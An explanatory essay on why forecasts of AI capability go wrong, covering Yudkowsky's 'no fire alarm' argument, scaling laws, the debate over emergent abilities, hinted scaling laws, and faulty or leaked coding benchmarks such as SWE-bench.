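In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky also describes a selection effect. If experts think that ten tasks will each take twenty years, and they are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, the first task a machine masters will almost certainly be one they thought harder than it was. Yudkowsky thinks that when the program Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that chess was easier than it looked, and not much about progress towards general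 intelligence.

### Judging by known methods

Yudkowsky also suspects that when researchers say something is decades away, they are estimating how long it would take with their current tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field can do with neural networks today. The most common answer was five. He didn't know the respondents' credentials, so this is only a rough indication of how quickly the tools improve.

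Go fits this explanation well, since the specialists advised against evaluating board positions and AlphaGo then learned to do it from examples. The 2012 ImageNet contest doesn't fit, because vision researchers had known the winning method for more than twenty years but misjudged what it could do at a larger scale.

Experts can also expect a problem to need a new method when a larger version of the old one is enough. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a network of similar size that reads in both. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's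 PaLM, which also reads in one direction only, did better than guessing.

### Famous benchmarks attract money

A forecast about AI can change what companies work on. When Yudkowsky asked a panel of researchers what AI could not do within two years, only two of them answered. He notes that Demis Hassabis was in the room, so the panellists knew that if they named something very difficult but possible, Hassabis might have DeepMind do it.

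Increased spending also helps explain why Go programs improved faster than expected, because the earlier trend came from small teams and Google then paid for a large one. But driverless cars arrived years late even though large companies spent heavily on them.

SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, is a milder exception. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often lists this benchmark first in model announcements, and that some people's job is to raise the score. Forecasters cited this attention, but their median forecast of 88% for 2025 was seven percentage points too high. Even counting every problem solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI tested, the total was 87%.

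### Smooth error, sudden skills

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss followed a power law:

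*L*(*N*) = (*N*_c / *N*)^0.076

*N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary, and *N*_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million weights and 2.38 for a billion, which means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token rises from about 6% to about 9%. Doubling the weights lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss requires roughly 9,000 times as many weights.

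Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Each law holds only if the other resources aren't holding the model back. None can hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Later versions therefore include a floor:

*L*(*C*) = *L*_∞ + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* can stand for size, data or computation, and *L*_∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* gets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such a formula as a universal theorem, because different experiments give different slopes.

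A scaling law predicts the loss, but most forecasts are about skills. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of success is then the step accuracy multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

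Raising the step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only about 11 percentage points to the final score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 adds about 80. Someone who looks only at final answers will see a long period of failure followed by a sudden rise.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. If a correct sum required getting three independent digits right, the larger two versions would have been right on about 43% and 93% of individual digits. That is still a steep rise, but the 13-billion version was clearly doing better than guessing.

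Ganguli and colleagues compare a single skill to one day's weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance changes slowly. They argue that the predictable average encourages companies to invest in larger models, although nobody knows which skills those models will have. Even after training, developers may not discover a skill until somebody happens to ask for it.

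This explanation partly fits the 2021 forecasts for MATH, because MATH problems take several steps and only the final answer counts. But Minerva's jump also depended on better training text and on majority voting among sampled answers. The explanation doesn't fit Go, where programs had been rising through the playing ranks for decades and specialists were still surprised.

### Are the jumps real?

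Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Their list includes arithmetic, exam questions and some ways of using a model. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers only once models had around 100 billion parameters. This may be why Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that writing out the steps made their much smaller models' answers worse.

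The model size at which a skill appears isn't fixed, however. Arithmetic ability rose sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues point out that better training data could lower the threshold.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reply that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. An addition test normally gives credit only if the whole answer is right. According to Quanta Magazine, the Stanford team also measured how much of each answer was right, and on that measure scores rose gradually as models got larger. (This is Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford, not the Go researcher.)

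Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that a gradual measure smooths some jumps but not all. In some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting values fall into two separate groups.

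The two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer's team is right that forecasters should track partial progress, which can show improvement while the official score is still zero. But someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs every digit of the total to be right, and for them the ability does appear suddenly.

### Predicting a large model's score from small ones

Developers would like to know a model's benchmark scores before paying to train it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment, and scores on one test of common sense moved up and down in one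 study but followed a clean curve in another.

That 39% depends on a strict standard, since a task that doesn't fit a simple curve can still be predictable in another way. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes predicting accuracy directly from the amount of training computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of using a fixed formula, to predict a model's future scores from its past ones. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an ordinary S-shaped curve.

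The hardest case is a benchmark on which all the small models score close to zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) deal with this by giving the models hints. In one version, a model sees a worked solution with some of the words hidden. They tested models trained with different amounts of computation on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Without hints, the models scored near zero until training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. With half the words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

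More help and more computation raised accuracy in similar ways, so the team could fit one formula to both:

accuracy = *L* + (*A* − *L*) / (1 + e^−(*aC* + *bH* + *c*))

*C* is the logarithm of the computation, *H* is the amount of help, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The full version also keeps accuracy from falling below a fixed minimum. Setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

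Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the team predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times more. Their forecast was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while a standard scaling law's was 13 points too low. The team's forecast used a stronger kind of hint, in which a more capable model helps choose each token. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The large models already existed, so these were tests on known results rather than forecasts registered in advance.

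Even an accurate law of this kind depends on the developer keeping the same training method. Hendrycks and colleagues' extrapolation for MATH failed because Google changed both the training text and the method for choosing an answer.

### Faulty and leaked tests

Flaws in a benchmark may also explain part of a surprise. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified probably held scores down. In one task, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. These faults remained even though three experts had checked every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

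The same audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), also found leaks, which raise scores. The problems come from public software projects, whose code and release notes many models are trained on. Given only a task's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the task and its official solution. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that was described in the software's later release notes but not in the task.

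OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro can be too easy as well as too hard, because some tests are so incomplete that a partial repair passes. Incomplete tests were the main problem in at most about 9% of the tasks, which leaves roughly a quarter of all tasks where a good solution could fail. If all of those were really impossible, the best possible score would be around 75%. A score of 80.3% suggests that models passed some of them by guessing the hidden requirements or remembering the answers. A forecast of 60% would have been too low, but no one could have said how much of the error came from underestimating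 the models' programming ability.

This explanation also fits FrontierMath, where corrections to faulty problems may account for a small part of the rise in scores. It doesn't fit Minerva, whose developers found no sign of memorised answers, or AlphaGo, which beat its opponents in public games.

### Will there be a warning sign?

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that people will never agree on a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everyone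 learns at once that leaving is acceptable.

He expects that every advance before AGI will be like smoke, because somebody can always say that the task turned out to be easy. He also describes three signs that leading researchers said would convince them: knowing how to build AGI with current tools, no longer finding their work difficult, and being impressed by a conversation with a machine. His example of difficult work is staying up until two in the morning to get a GAN to stabilise. He thinks all three signs would come too late. According to a passage that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes from the essay, those who wait will at best act when it is too late to help much. (MIRI is the research institute where Yudkowsky works.)

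Yudkowsky's historical evidence is weaker than his account of the psychology. He says that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also says that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. But events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and people remember both remarks because success followed so soon. Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people who predicted a long wait were right. He argues that a breakthrough two years away can feel the same as one fifty years away to a researcher who doesn't yet see how to achieve it.

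If AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery, a forecast that never gets any closer could be reasonable. A reader of the essay explained why with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

People who rely on trends reply that progress in AI is less like rolling a die than like climbing measurable steps. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation of the strength of Go programs was off by only a year or two, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that people can rarely time advances confidently more than two years ahead. However, winning at Go is a clear event, and no one has a scale that ends at AGI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that certain milestones would serve as "canaries", warning that AGI is approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism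 Forum, objects that this helps only if plenty of time passes between reaching those milestones and AGI.

Later events support both sides. When ChatGPT appeared, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the third sign, an impressive conversation, had come. Researchers still disagree, and about a fifth of those in the October 2026 poll said that AGI already exists. But the surveys' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier around the time of ChatGPT's release. So researchers can greatly change their estimates in response to evidence without agreeing that an alarm has sounded.

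### What improves forecasts

Extending a trend is a good start, and participants in the 2022 tournament found it hard to beat, but the forecast depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. A straight line reaches 25% three years later. On an S-shaped curve where the odds of success grow by the same factor each year, the score rises to 19%, 33% and then 51% over the same three years. The choice of curve matters most when scores start low, as they did on MATH in 2021 and on the hard programming problems in 2025.

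Forecasters can use past errors to judge how wide their intervals should be. In the survey for 2025, the median forecasts for benchmarks scored in percentages missed by up to 20 points. A similar forecast for the following year should allow for an error of about 20 points in either direction, and more over a longer period.

Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel, but shared errors remain. In 2021, for example, nearly everyone made the same mistake about the MATH benchmark. Suppose each forecaster's own errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the error they all share has a standard deviation of 15. A single forecaster's total error then has a standard deviation of 25 points. Averaging 25 forecasters reduces it to about 15.5, and adding thousands more would hardly reduce it further.

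Writing down the reasons for a forecast in advance lets people find such mistakes later. For example, Epoch AI found that some respondents to the 2025 survey had started from an outdated SWE-bench score of 55%, when OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. In the same survey, the median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had argued that models couldn't invent truly new threats. They may have been right, but the rating could also rise if models gave enough help to people with only basic training, and OpenAI raised it on that basis.
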